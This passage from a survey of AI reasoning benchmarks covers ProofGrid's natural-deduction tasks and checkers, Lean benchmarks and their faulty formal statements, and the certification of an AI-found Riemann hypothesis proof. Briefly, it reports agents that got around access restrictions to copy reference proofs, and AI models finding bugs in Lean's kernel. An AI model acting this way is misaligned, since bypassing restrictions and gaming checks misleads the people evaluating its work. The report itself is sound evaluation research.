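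1. Line 1 adds A to the list until the closing brace.
2. Line 2 applies modus ponens (`mp`) to premise-1 and A. Both are on the list and the result is B, so the checker accepts the line and adds B.
3. Line 3 derives C from premise-2 and B in the same way.
4. Line 4 cites C and its denial, which together give `false`, a contradiction.
5. The brace on line 5 discharges the assumption. A, B, C and `false` leave the list, and `(A ==> false)` joins it, because the contradiction depended on A.
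6. Line 6 concludes that A is not the case. This is the goal, so the checker accepts the proof.

If a later line cited B, the checker would reject that line, because B was proved only under the assumption of A. Some ProofGrid proofs nest assumptions many levels deep, and a model has to track which statements it can cite at each level. The ProofWriter proofs in earlier sections never require this.

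### Four things to do with a proof

ProofGrid's tasks are of four kinds, which the proof above can illustrate:

- **Writing.** The model receives the premises and the goal, and writes the proof.
- **Checking.** The model receives a complete proof and decides whether it is correct. If it rejects the proof, it must also identify the first error.
- **Unmasking.** The model fills in hidden formulas and rule names. Line 2 might become `MASK1 BY mp on premise-1, MASK2`. Modus ponens needs A to get anything from premise-1, so MASK2 is A and MASK1 is B.
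- **Gap-filling.** The model supplies whole missing stretches. If lines 2 to 4 became `GAP-1`, line 6 would still need `(A ==> false)`, so the model would have to derive `false` from A.

To grade the last two kinds, a program inserts the model's answer into the proof and runs the checker on the result. Any valid completion earns credit, even if it differs from the original proof.

The seven tasks that don't use NDL include three on chains of equations and four in two other proof languages, described below.

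### Knowledge that abstract letters leave in place

Arkoudas and Batzoglou chose abstract letters to test the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, which psychologists call fluid intelligence, rather than stored knowledge. Because the letters have no real-world meaning, models can't use what they know about the world to skip steps, as InstructGPT could with cats in PrOntoQA. The new language also means that models can't have memorised proofs written in it and don't have to use the specialised proof systems found in benchmarks of formal mathematics.

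But other knowledge still helps, because NDL's rules are standard textbook logic and its braces and semicolons resemble those of common programming languages. Most models wrote some proofs with constructions that are not in NDL but are in Athena, the larger proof language from which NDL is taken. Arkoudas and Batzoglou attribute this to habits from training.

A stronger counterexample comes from a set of 70 problems that disguise a map-colouring puzzle as formulas. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the puzzle in more than a dozen of them. In one, it worked out that groups of three letters stood for the three possible colours of a point. It then found four points that were all connected to each other, which would need four different colours, and based its proof on this.

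Arkoudas and Batzoglou concede that these problems don't test only fluid reasoning. They argue that reconstructing a hidden graph from formulas is itself hard reasoning, unlike recalling a memorised proof. That seems right, but it supports a weaker claim than the original one. A model that knows about graph colouring has an easier route to the proof, so the score still depends partly on knowledge.

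ProofGrid was also meant to have tasks that a model could not hand to an existing program, as it could with Sudoku. The paper argues that no standard algorithm exists for writing NDL proofs and that a model could not realistically build one while answering. However, the team wrote a theorem prover that produces NDL proofs, and they solved the harder problems with existing provers such as Vampire. The tasks therefore prevent the use of solvers only when models have no tools. A current coding agent could probably write a suitable prover, and its score would then measure programming more than deduction.

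### A sound plan with one wrong grouping

Gemini 2.5 Pro failed one problem although its plan was correct. It had to prove that four conditions together imply "B or C" and also "if B, then F and not A". The conditions were:

1. Either A implies `~(E | ~C)`, or `~B & (C | E)` holds.
2. Either `E & ~E` holds, or B implies F.
3. E.
4. B.

Gemini explained its strategy in English. "B or C" follows immediately from B. In condition 2, the first option is a contradiction, so B implies F, and F follows. If A were true, the first option in condition 1 would contradict E and the second would contradict B, so "not A" must hold.

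The formal proof went wrong almost at once. In NDL, `p & q & r` means `p & (q & r)`, so the rule `left-and`, which extracts the left part of an "and" statement, gives `p`. Gemini wrote that it gave `p & q`, as if the formula were `(p & q) & r`, although the prompt had explained the grouping. The strict checker rejected the line. But `p & q` does follow from `p & q & r`, so Gemini misapplied the rule without making an invalid inference.

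### The lenient checker

Arkoudas and Batzoglou built a second checker that overlooks slips like this, which they call instrumented. It first repairs the text, then checks the steps with some tolerance. Among other things, it forgives:

- missing or extra semicolons, braces and parentheses
- a label where NDL requires a formula
- `~~p` in place of `p`, or the reverse
- `B & A` in place of `A & B`, and the same for "or"
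- `left-and` where the step needs `right-and`, and similar mix-ups in the rules for "or" and "if and only if"

It still rejects a step that uses a formula the proof has not established or whose conclusion doesn't follow. The last three allowances don't let such steps through, because the conclusion follows from what the proof has already established. Repairing braces involves more guesswork, since their position determines where an assumption ends.

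The lenient checker can also reject sound reasoning. DeepSeek's reasoning model once argued from "p or q" by showing that p leads to the goal and that q is impossible. That establishes the goal, but NDL's rule for cases requires both branches to end with the goal. Arkoudas and Batzoglou did not repair this error because that would have meant writing part of the proof for the model.

The table compares the two checkers on two proof-writing tasks. The easy task has 400 problems, three quarters of which use at most three different letters. The other has 200 problems about faulty circuits. In a small example, gate 1 negates B and gate 2 takes the AND of the result and A, so a working circuit outputs "A and not B". The premises state what each gate does if it works, and that A is true and B is false but the output is false. The model has to prove that at least one gate is broken. Scores are in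 percent.

| Model | Easy, strict | Easy, lenient | Circuits, strict | Circuits, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 | 99 | 44 | 94 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93 | 99 | 10 | 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84 | 98 | 12 | 87 |
| GPT-5.1 | 78 | 97 | 3 | 82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60 | 94 | 3 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21 | 60 | 0 | 9 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 26 | 49 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23 | 35 | 0 | 1 |

The lenient checker raises the easy scores by 19 points on average. Mid-ranked models tend to gain the most, because they often find a workable plan but make small errors in writing it down. Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 all beat Gemini 2.5 Pro under the strict checker but fall behind it under the lenient one.

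Depending on the checker, GPT-5.1 solves either most of the circuit problems or almost none. All 200 problems share one template, so a model that finds the general method can apply it to every one. This may partly explain why Claude Opus 4.5 is so far behind on them, even though it matches the best models on the easy task.

### Whether a slip should count

The argument for lenient scoring is that the models had never seen NDL. Even an excellent logician would make some mistakes when first writing in a new language, and a strict score would not distinguish those mistakes from an inability to find a proof.

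On the other hand, NDL takes only a few pages to describe, and the prompt includes examples. Learning unfamiliar rules is arguably the first part of any test of fluid reasoning. Some mistakes also contradict the rule's name, as when DeepSeek-R1 used `left-and` to get C from `A & C`. Arkoudas and Batzoglou present both arguments and conclude that models plan proofs considerably better than they write them out.

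Models that make fewer slips tend to solve more problems. In the gap-filling task, the correlation between a model's accuracy and the number of repairs it needed per 100 lines was −0.82. Newer models may simply be better at both, so this correlation doesn't show whether a slip is a failure of reasoning.

The lenient score is better evidence of whether a model can find a proof, and the strict score shows whether another program could use that proof as written. A model could probably correct many of these slips if the checker reported them, but both scores are for proofs that the models had to submit without running the checker.

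### Harder proofs to write

ProofGrid's third writing task has 300 problems from eight families of combinatorial puzzles, including the disguised colouring puzzles. NDL proofs of these would be very long, so models use NDL₀, which replaces all the inference rules with the single form `p from p1, ..., pn`. A solver accepts a step if `p` follows from the cited formulas.

A step can cite at most five formulas. Before Arkoudas and Batzoglou set this limit, OpenAI's models tried to prove the goal in one line by citing all the premises. A model could still get around the limit by joining the premises, five at a time, into larger and larger "and" statements, but Arkoudas and Batzoglou saw no model try this.

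The fourth writing task uses a Hilbert system, which has three axiom patterns and modus ponens. It doesn't allow temporary assumptions, so even simple statements can be awkward to prove. For example, o4-mini needed seven lines to prove that if "not A" implies A, then A.

The next table gives percentage scores for these two tasks and the main checking and completion tasks. Where ProofGrid reports both strict and lenient scores, the table shows the lenient ones.

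| Task | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek 3.1 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, combinatorial | 72 | 53 | 44 | 33 | 8 | 2 |
| Writing, Hilbert system | 71 | 39 | 14 | 12 | 4 | 1 |
| Checking, NDL | 94 | 92 | 92 | 90 | 45 | 47 |
| Checking, combinatorial | 96 | 84 | 93 | 76 | 30 | 1 |
| Unmasking | 98 | 90 | 89 | 81 | 25 | 9 |
| Gap-filling | 92 | 93 | 94 | 75 | 30 | 29 |

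These results date from April 2026 or earlier, so newer models may well do better.

Scores on the combinatorial problems varied widely between families. Most of the top models solved nearly all the problems made of long chains of implications, but no model reached 40% on the subset cardinality family. Those problems describe a network of links between a left and a right group of points. One set of formulas requires at least half of the links at each left point to be selected, and another requires at most half of the links at each right point to be selected. Arkoudas and Batzoglou chose networks where the two requirements conflict.

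Someone who could see the network could find the conflict by counting. But the formulas contain no numbers, and no small group of them is contradictory, so a model has to combine many formulas to find the conflict. Some of the easier families have larger problems, so size doesn't explain the difficulty.

### Right verdicts and the errors behind them

The main NDL checking task has 300 proofs, half of them correct. A model that rejects a faulty proof earns credit only if it also finds the first error. If only the verdicts counted, GPT-4o's score would rise from 23% to 51%, about what guessing would give, and o3's would rise from 82% to 92%. The weakest models often tended to give the same verdict whether or not the proof was correct. DeepSeek-V3 rejected 291 of the 300 proofs, while Llama 3.1 405B accepted 84%.

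The high scores for checking combinatorial proofs call for more caution. Only 53 of those 300 proofs contain an error, and a model doesn't have to justify accepting a proof. Always answering "correct" would therefore score 82%, barely below GPT-5.2's 84%. On the 53 faulty proofs alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88%, Claude Opus 4.5 75% and GPT-5.2 64%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 did worse on gap-filling than on the easy writing task, even though gap-filling supplies part of the proof. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94% on writing and 75% on gap-filling, and Grok 4 scored 85% and 69%. Arkoudas and Batzoglou suggest that a model writing its own proof can choose a familiar approach, whereas a model filling gaps has to work out someone else's. Claude Opus 4 scored only 14% on gap-filling, but mainly because it returned incorrectly formatted answers to about two thirds of the problems.

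### Proofs of several hundred lines

Three challenge tasks, with 50 problems each, use much longer proofs. Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested only the four strongest models on them, including GPT-5.4, which they did not test on the main tasks. Scores are again in percent.

| Task | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | 44 | 64 | 48 | 65 |
| Unmasking | 38 | 32 | 34 | 6 |
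| Gap-filling | 51 | 35 | 25 | 0 |

Because there were only 50 problems, most of these figures could be off by about 13 points. Even so, Claude Opus 4.5's results are striking because it was among the best at checking long proofs but completed almost none.

In the checking task, 41 of the 50 proofs are correct, so always answering "correct" would again score 82%, more than any of the models did. They must have rejected many correct proofs. Arkoudas and Batzoglou take this to mean that the models were not reliably picking up the relevant structure, but very rare mistakes could have the same effect. If a model wrongly objects to a correct line with probability *f*, independently each time, the chance that it accepts a correct proof of *N* lines is:

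(1 − *f*)^*N*

The proofs average 839 lines, compared with roughly 30 in the main checking task. A model that recognized 99.9% of correct lines as correct would accept 97% of correct 30-line proofs, but only about 43% of correct 839-line proofs.

Unmasking is also scored all-or-nothing. Individual masks are easier in the long proofs than in the short ones because the surrounding steps are more complete. Arkoudas and Batzoglou tried some of the long proofs by hand and made steady progress, and they think someone used to such proofs could finish one with enough time and patience. If a proof had 500 masks and a model filled each correctly 99.8% of the time, it would complete the proof only about 37% of the time. So these scores reflect sustained accuracy more than understanding of the rules.

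### Steps that models reject when they see them alone

Models also judge the same kind of step differently from one proof to the next. One NDL rule takes "p or q" and the denial of one option, and derives the other option. The prompt defines B and `~B` as denials of each other. In some proofs, GPT-5.2 rejected steps on the grounds that the denial works in only one direction. In others, it accepted steps that are invalid under that one-way reading.

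Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested this more systematically with the combinatorial writing task. In one proof, GPT-5.2 invalidly derived A15 from "A16 or A15". When they showed the model only that inference, it rejected the inference and gave a counterexample in which A16 is true and A15 is false.

In a repeat of the test, nine of the strongest models each judged invalid steps from their own proofs, one from every proof that contained any. There were 928 steps in total, and each model rejected all of its own. A model that rejected every step it saw would get the same result, but this explanation is unlikely because the models also gave suitable counterexamples. The models rated the errors as easy to spot, with averages below 2 on a scale from 1 to 5.

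The Epistemic Stability Index (ESI) turns these contradictions into a score. If *x* is the share of a model's proofs that conflict with its separate judgements, then:

ESI = 1 − log(1 + γ*x*) / log(1 + γ)

The constant γ, which Arkoudas and Batzoglou set to 5, makes the first few contradictions lower the score more than later ones do. A model with no contradictions scores 1, and a model that contradicts itself in every proof scores 0.

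GPT-5.2 had 58 such proofs out of 300, so *x* = 0.193. The calculation is:

ESI = 1 − log(1 + 5 × 0.193) / log 6 = 1 − 0.38 = 0.62

About 19% of GPT-5.2's proofs conflict with its own judgements, though Arkoudas and Batzoglou read the index as a nearly 40% chance of conflict for any one proof. The logarithm makes the index fall faster than the share of consistent proofs, so the index is not a probability. Without the logarithm, GPT-5.2 would score 0.81.

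| Model | Proofs passed (%) | Proofs with a step the model rejects (%) | ESI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 53 | 19 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72 | 20 | 0.61 |
| o3 | 22 | 26 | 0.53 |
| Grok 4 | 48 | 27 | 0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 30 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38 | 38 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.1 | 46 | 41 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 37 | 53 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33 | 54 | 0.27 |

A pass rate doesn't distinguish between a model that can't recognize a step as invalid and one that can but writes the step anyway. The test does, and the model recognized every sampled step as invalid. ProofWriter reported the opposite mismatch in a model trained on shallow proofs, which wrote correct deeper proofs but failed to confirm some of their steps.

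Arkoudas and Batzoglou conclude that the models have the relevant knowledge but lose track of it during a long proof. But Gemini 3.1 Pro may just have confused two labels when it once cited premise-16 for a conclusion that follows from premise-15. A model that can't find a valid proof may also write an invalid step to reach the goal, as InstructGPT did when it invented a rule about wumpuses.

A high ESI doesn't necessarily mean that a model writes good proofs, either. The index counts only contradictions, so a model that submitted 300 blank proofs would score a perfect 1. This probably raises o3's ESI, which is higher than Gemini 3 Pro's even though o3 passed far fewer proofs. Many of o3's failures were empty proofs, submitted after it gave up or wrongly decided that the goal did not follow.

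Counting only failed proofs removes most of this advantage for models that pass more often, but not for blank answers. By that measure, GPT-5.2 scores 0.38 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 0.14, meaning that about 41% of GPT-5.2's failed proofs and 73% of Gemini's contained a step that the model would reject. By rechecking its steps one at a time, Gemini could therefore catch an error in most of its failed proofs, while GPT-5.2 could do so in fewer than half of its own. Each model would still have to find a valid step to replace the bad one.

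## Lean benchmarks: proofs of formal mathematical statements

ProofGrid's language, NDL, can't express statements about numbers or functions. Benchmarks of formal mathematics often use Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that can express research-level theorems. Lean proofs can also cite results from Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that Mathlib held nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions by October 2026.

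### A theorem and its proof

The NDL example about A, B and C takes three lines in Lean:

```
theorem not_a (A B C : Prop)
    (h1 : A → B) (h2 : B → C) (h3 : ¬C) : ¬A :=
  fun a => h3 (h2 (h1 a))
```

The first two lines are the statement, which introduces three propositions, names the premises `h1`, `h2` and `h3`, and gives the goal, "not A". The last line is the same proof as in NDL, with the assumption A named `a`. In Lean, "not A" means "A leads to a contradiction", so the proof is complete once `h3` gives the contradiction.

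That proof is fully spelled out, but for longer theorems, people and models usually write tactics, which are commands that tell Lean how to build the proof. Lean runs the tactics and passes the resulting proof to its kernel, a small program that checks every step against Lean's rules. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe this design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. A tactic can have a bug and a language model can write nonsense, but the kernel should reject any faulty proof they produce.

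If the kernel accepts a proof, the goal follows from the stated premises, under Lean's axioms and the definitions that the statement uses. This holds whether a person, a tactic or a language model produced the proof.

### miniF2F and PutnamBench

miniF2F has 488 problems, divided equally into a validation set and a test set. They come from textbooks and from competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the American school contests AMC and AIME. PutnamBench uses problems from the Putnam, a North American competition for undergraduates, and its Lean version has 672.

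Each problem is a Lean statement with `sorry` in place of a proof, which the model has to supply. Lean compiles a file containing `sorry` with a warning, so people can use it to mark unfinished proofs. In *MerLean-Prover* (2026), a proof passes only if the code builds cleanly, the statement is unchanged, and the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, with no `sorry` anywhere in the results it uses.

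Some Putnam problems ask for an answer as well as a proof. In the more widely reported version of PutnamBench, the statement includes the answer, so the model only has to prove that the answer is correct.

Scores on that version rose from nearly 0% to 100% in about two years. The first four rows come from the January 2026 leaderboard in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026), and the last from *Numina Fuse* (2026).

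| System | Problems proved, out of 672 |
|---|---|
| ABEL (2024) | 7 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (2025) | 47 |
| Seed-Prover (2025) | 329 |
| Aleph Prover (January 2026) | 668 |
| Aleph Prover, Humanfia, NEAR AI and Forall (August–September 2026) | 672 |

A fifth system, Midas Prover, also proved all 672 without being given the answers.

Costs have fallen too. Aleph Prover spent an average of $68 per problem in January. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) reports an average of $4.72 with Claude Opus 5 and lists NEAR AI's system, which uses DeepSeek V4, at $0.17.

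On miniF2F, the best result in the survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) is Seed-Prover's, with 243 of the 244 test problems proved. Neither benchmark can now distinguish between the leading systems, but a newer one still can. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) contains 50 theorems from one of the most prestigious mathematics journals, and by 2 October 2026 the best system had proved 40 of them.

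### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The kernel never sees the problem in words, so it can't tell whether the formal statement says the same thing. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, gives an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solution in positive whole numbers if *n* is at least 3. The attempt reads:

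```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The statement that no natural numbers satisfy a³ + b³ = c³ is false in Lean, because Lean's natural numbers, ℕ, include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody can prove it, and repeated failures might lead someone to look for the mistake. A statement that is weaker than the intended theorem is harder to notice, because a model can prove it and get credit.

One of miniF2F's AMC problems has this fault. Three whole numbers *A*, *M* and *C*, none of them negative, add up to 12. The question asks for the maximum of *AMC* + *AM* + *MC* + *AC*, and the answer is 112, which the expression reaches when all three numbers are 4. The formal version was:

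```
theorem amc12_2000_p12 (a m c : ℕ) (h₀ : a + m + c = 12) :
    a * m * c + a * m + m * c + a * c ≤ 112 := by sorry
```

This means that the expression never exceeds 112, but not that it ever equals 112. The formal statement would still be true, and easier to prove, with the wrong answer 2,160 in place of 112. Each number is at most 12, so the expression is at most 12³ + 3 × 12² = 2,160.

*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) corrected this problem with Mathlib's `IsGreatest`, which requires a number to be in a set and at least as large as every other member. It also put back the five answer options, so that a model has to find the right one.

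They audited all 488 problems by hand and found three serious kinds of fault:

| Formal statement in miniF2F | Number of problems |
|---|---|
| Unprovable as written | 16 |
| Simpler than the original problem | 88 |
| Much simpler than the original problem | 81 |

If these groups don't overlap, they make up 38% of the benchmark. Ospanov and colleagues corrected more than 300 Lean statements in total, including some with smaller discrepancies.

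The faults distorted scores in both directions. Goedel-V2, the strongest of the five provers tested, proved 73 of the 81 much simpler statements, but only 55 once the statements matched the original problems. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 fell from 47 to 17. On the 16 statements that had been unprovable, Goedel-V2 went from proving none to proving 9. The easy statements had the larger effect, and Goedel-V2's overall score on the test set fell from 82.0% to 74.2%.

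Thirteen of the unprovable statements were in the test set, so no system could have proved more than 231 of the 244 problems in that version. Seed-Prover proved 243, so it must have been tested on a version with at least some of the mistakes corrected. A miniF2F score is hard to interpret without knowing which version of the statements was used.

The perfect scores on PutnamBench show that all 672 formal statements are provable. They don't show that none of them is too easy.

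### How hard it is to state a theorem correctly

Careful experts also make these mistakes. People wrote and reviewed the 50 *Annals* statements by hand, but Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then found mistakes in 11 of them. For another seven, the published paper had left out an assumption, usually trivial, without which the theorem was false.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) is a growing collection of formal statements, including many open problems. It had corrected 291 wrong statements by May 2026. By October, the number of corrections had reached 511, and the collection contained 3,604 statements. Its maintainers sometimes run AI provers on it, partly because an unexpected proof can reveal that a statement was wrong.

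Models are less reliable at judging translations. Ospanov and colleagues used the model Herald to translate the miniF2F test problems into Lean. An LLM judge accepted 97.5% of the translations, but human experts accepted only 62.7%. LogicGraph has a similar problem with every proof step it translates, whereas a Lean benchmark needs only one correct statement per problem, which people can check once and reuse.

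### What else a reviewer has to inspect

A file can compile, and state the right theorem, without being a satisfactory proof. In *Palomar*, which announces a registry of Lean-verified mathematics, Tao (2026) warns that it takes some work to establish what a collection of Lean files proves, especially for people who don't know Lean well. Apart from the statement itself, a reviewer has to consider:

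- **Added axioms.** Lean lets anyone declare a new axiom, and a proof could simply assume its conclusion this way. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on.
- **Unfinished parts.** A proof without `sorry` may cite a lemma that contains one. The list of axioms exposes this too.
- **Definitions.** One miniF2F problem used Mathlib's power function to write a cube root. For negative numbers, that function doesn't give the cube root taught in school, and the statement was false as a result. A model could also redefine a term. Lwin points out that if `IsGreatest` meant only "is in the set", a theorem about a maximum would look unchanged but would no longer say that the number is the largest.
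- **The software version.** The kernel is a program and can have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a brief spike in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel and in other proof checkers.

A proof can pass a benchmark's checks while depending on unfinished lemmas. In one test on a 100-task subset of VeriSoftBench, a benchmark of proofs about software taken from existing Lean projects, Lwin's system solved every task under the benchmark's own rules but only 89 under a stricter rule about axioms. The other 11 proofs depended on project lemmas that were unfinished or relied on compiled code without a full proof. The benchmark's reference proofs had the same dependencies, so the model had not introduced them.

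Independent re-checking deals with much of this. A reviewer keeps a trusted copy of the statement in a separate file, and a program checks that the submitted theorem matches it exactly, including the definitions. Comparator, a tool listed in Lean's package index, Reservoir, does this and also rejects proofs that use axioms outside an approved list. The reviewer can then export the proof as plain data and run it through several independently written checkers, which are unlikely to all share the same bug.

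Breitner had not yet seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being told to. Copying is a more immediate concern for benchmarks. Lwin found runs in which agents got around access restrictions, reached the reference solutions, and produced proofs 99% to 100% identical to them. The kernel accepts copied proofs, so a fair test also has to control what the model can read.

### The Riemann hypothesis

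The largest test of these methods so far came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude. The zeros of the zeta function are closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. The hypothesis is that all of them have real part ½, except the well-understood ones at the negative even numbers. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859.

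The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, far too long for people to read line by line in any reasonable time. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports four checks:

1. The formal statement is correct. It was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people built it and got the same exported proof.
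3. The code proves that statement. Two independent tools compared the theorem with a separate file that contained only Mathlib's version.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted the exported proof. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs of their own that they can't accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory is sound.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, the main theorems depended only on the three standard axioms, and a second kernel accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and results they rely on. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, also written with Claude. It proves exactly the same theorems, and six kernels accepted it.

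Programs did almost all of this work, but people still had to confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It helped that Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published the statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year earlier, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. The statement is also short and uses definitions that many people had already worked with.

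Other theorems are much harder to certify. In 2026, the company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills thousands of journal pages. The meaning of the formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, mostly written by AI. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully, and considers the proof's existence the best evidence that the statement is right. A proof is decent evidence that the statement isn't false, but weaker evidence that it isn't easier to prove than the intended theorem.

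Sometimes the formal theorem isn't the advertised one. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 mathematical results in October 2026. In about 38 cases, according to Xena, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not said that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code compiled could easily conclude that the main theorem had been verified.

Certification also doesn't explain why a theorem is true. Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann proof, written with three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November but still relied on 13 intermediate claims that it took from the Lean version or left for later.

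### One tactic, many steps

Lean's automation makes it hard to tell how much reasoning a model has done. In an example on Lean's website, a single tactic, `grind`, is the whole proof of Euler's four-square identity, which expresses the product of two sums of four squares as another sum of four squares.

Proving the identity by hand means expanding both sides. The left side gives 4 × 4 = 16 terms. The right side has four squares of four-term sums, and each square expands to 10 terms. Of these 40 terms, 24 cancel, and the remaining 16 match the left side. Justifying every rearrangement from the basic laws of arithmetic would take hundreds of small steps. The model only has to predict that `grind` will work, because `grind` builds the proof and the kernel checks it.

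Ospanov and colleagues report that models of Goedel-Prover's generation relied heavily on automated tactics such as `nlinarith`, which proves inequalities, and that the longest proof Goedel-Prover wrote for miniF2F had only about ten lines. Kimina-Prover later wrote proofs of several hundred lines.

The number of lines in a proof isn't a good measure of reasoning either. One version of the Riemann proof is more than 200 times as long as the other, though both prove the same theorems. Unlike a step in ProofWriter, a line of Lean can do anything from renaming a variable to solving the whole problem. Running only the automated tactics on every problem would at least show which ones need a model.

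### Does a Lean score measure reasoning or knowledge of Lean?

A model also needs to know Lean's syntax and what Mathlib contains. If a proof needs the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a model that knows its name in Mathlib can cite it in one line, while another model may have to prove it from scratch. *ProofSketcher* (Kommuru, Khanvilkar and Parekh, 2026) argues that many failures in formal proving come from a missing lemma name or side condition rather than difficult logic. Arkoudas and Batzoglou designed ProofGrid to avoid this dependence on mathematical knowledge.

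The software around the model also affects how many tasks it solves. On the VeriSoftBench subset, Lwin's framework solved all 100 tasks when it ran GPT-5.6 Sol through the coding tool Codex, but only 70 when it ran the same model at the same effort setting through another tool, OpenCode. *From Solvers to Research* makes the general point that solve rates depend on the library, the available automation, the interface and the budget as well as the model's behaviour.

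One argument for these benchmarks is that formal mathematics is worth measuring for its own sake. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026), a research mathematician, uses Lean and AI to verify and improve new papers. Knowing Mathlib is part of the skill for this work, much as knowing the literature is for any mathematician. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) think that a well-coordinated effort to formalize mathematics could greatly expand mathematical discovery, but they warn that a rushed one could do lasting damage. Their concern suggests that a benchmark for this work should eventually measure more than whether the kernel accepts a proof, since a library also needs good definitions and reusable results.

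Lean scores are good evidence of whether a system can produce checked mathematics, but weaker evidence of how well two models reason relative to each other. A low score is especially hard to interpret, because the model may have had the right argument and failed to express it in Lean. A high score on old competition problems is also ambiguous, because many solutions are public and the model may have learned the argument in training and only had to formalise it. That couldn't explain a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because there is no known proof to learn.

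## What proof scores predict about other reasoning

When Lean's kernel accepts a proof, that settles whether the proof is valid. It doesn't settle how often the same model would prove similar theorems, or whether it would reason well about a contract or a diagnosis. People often treat a high benchmark score as evidence of all three, but each claim needs its own evidence:

| Claim | What would support it |
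|---|---|
| This proof is valid | A checker accepts it, and the statement is the intended one |
| The model reliably finds proofs like this | A high success rate on many new problems, including some generated in a different way |
| The model reasons well on other tasks | Results on those tasks, compared across many models or before and after training on proofs |

Reliability matters less when a checker is available. If a model finds a valid proof in 5% of independent attempts, it will find at least one in 32 attempts about 81% of the time (1 − 0.95³²), and the checker can pick it out. Without a checker, a user of the same model would get an invalid proof 19 times out of 20.

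A success rate can also depend on details that have nothing to do with logic. Blocksworld puzzles ask for a plan to rearrange stacks of blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld changes only the names of things. Juran and colleagues confirmed that the two versions have the same structure. Yet the accuracy of models older than OpenAI's o1 fell from as much as 62.6% to under 5% when the names changed.

### Two samples of the same puzzles

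In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) built a family of puzzles called SimpleLogic. Each puzzle has 5 to 30 adjectives, facts ("Alice is happy"), rules with one to three conditions, and a question about whether another adjective follows. The puzzles take up to six steps to solve. The team trained BERT, an early language model, to answer only true or false.

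The puzzles come from two methods. The rules-first method draws facts and rules at random, then works out the answer. The labels-first method decides at random which adjectives are true, then draws facts and rules that fit. Both methods cover the whole family of puzzles. The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent.

| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | Depth 3 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules-first | Rules-first | 99.9 | 99.3 | 95.5 |
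| Rules-first | Labels-first | 99.8 | 96.0 | 57.3 |
| Labels-first | Labels-first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.0 |
| Labels-first | Rules-first | 97.3 | 54.2 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.4 | 95.6 |
| Both | Labels-first, with more alternative proofs | 98.1 | 80.3 | 55.2 |

A model that had learned to deduce would do well on every row, because the correct method is the same for all of them. BERT did well only on the kind of sample it had trained on. Even after it trained on both kinds, a small change to the labels-first method lowered its accuracy at depth 6 to 55.2%.

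BERT was large enough to do better. Zhang and colleagues set its weights by hand so that it solved every puzzle up to depth 10, but ordinary training didn't produce those weights.

### Counting rules instead of applying them

In these puzzles, adding a rule can make new conclusions provable but never invalidates an existing proof, so puzzles with more rules are more likely to have the answer "true". In the rules-first sample, the answer was true for 49.9% of puzzles with 38 rules and 92.7% of puzzles with 80, so a program could get most of the 80-rule puzzles right by counting the rules without reading them.

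Other features also predict the answer, and combining them predicts it better. Of the puzzles with 15 facts, 90.8% had the answer "true". Restricting these to a narrow range of average rule length raised the share to 97.5%, and also requiring exactly 58 rules raised it to 99.1%.

A designer could remove such a cue by discarding "true" puzzles until the two answers are equally common. If a share *P* of the puzzles in a group are true, only 2(1 − *P*) of the group survives, so the generator has to produce *k* times as many puzzles to begin with:

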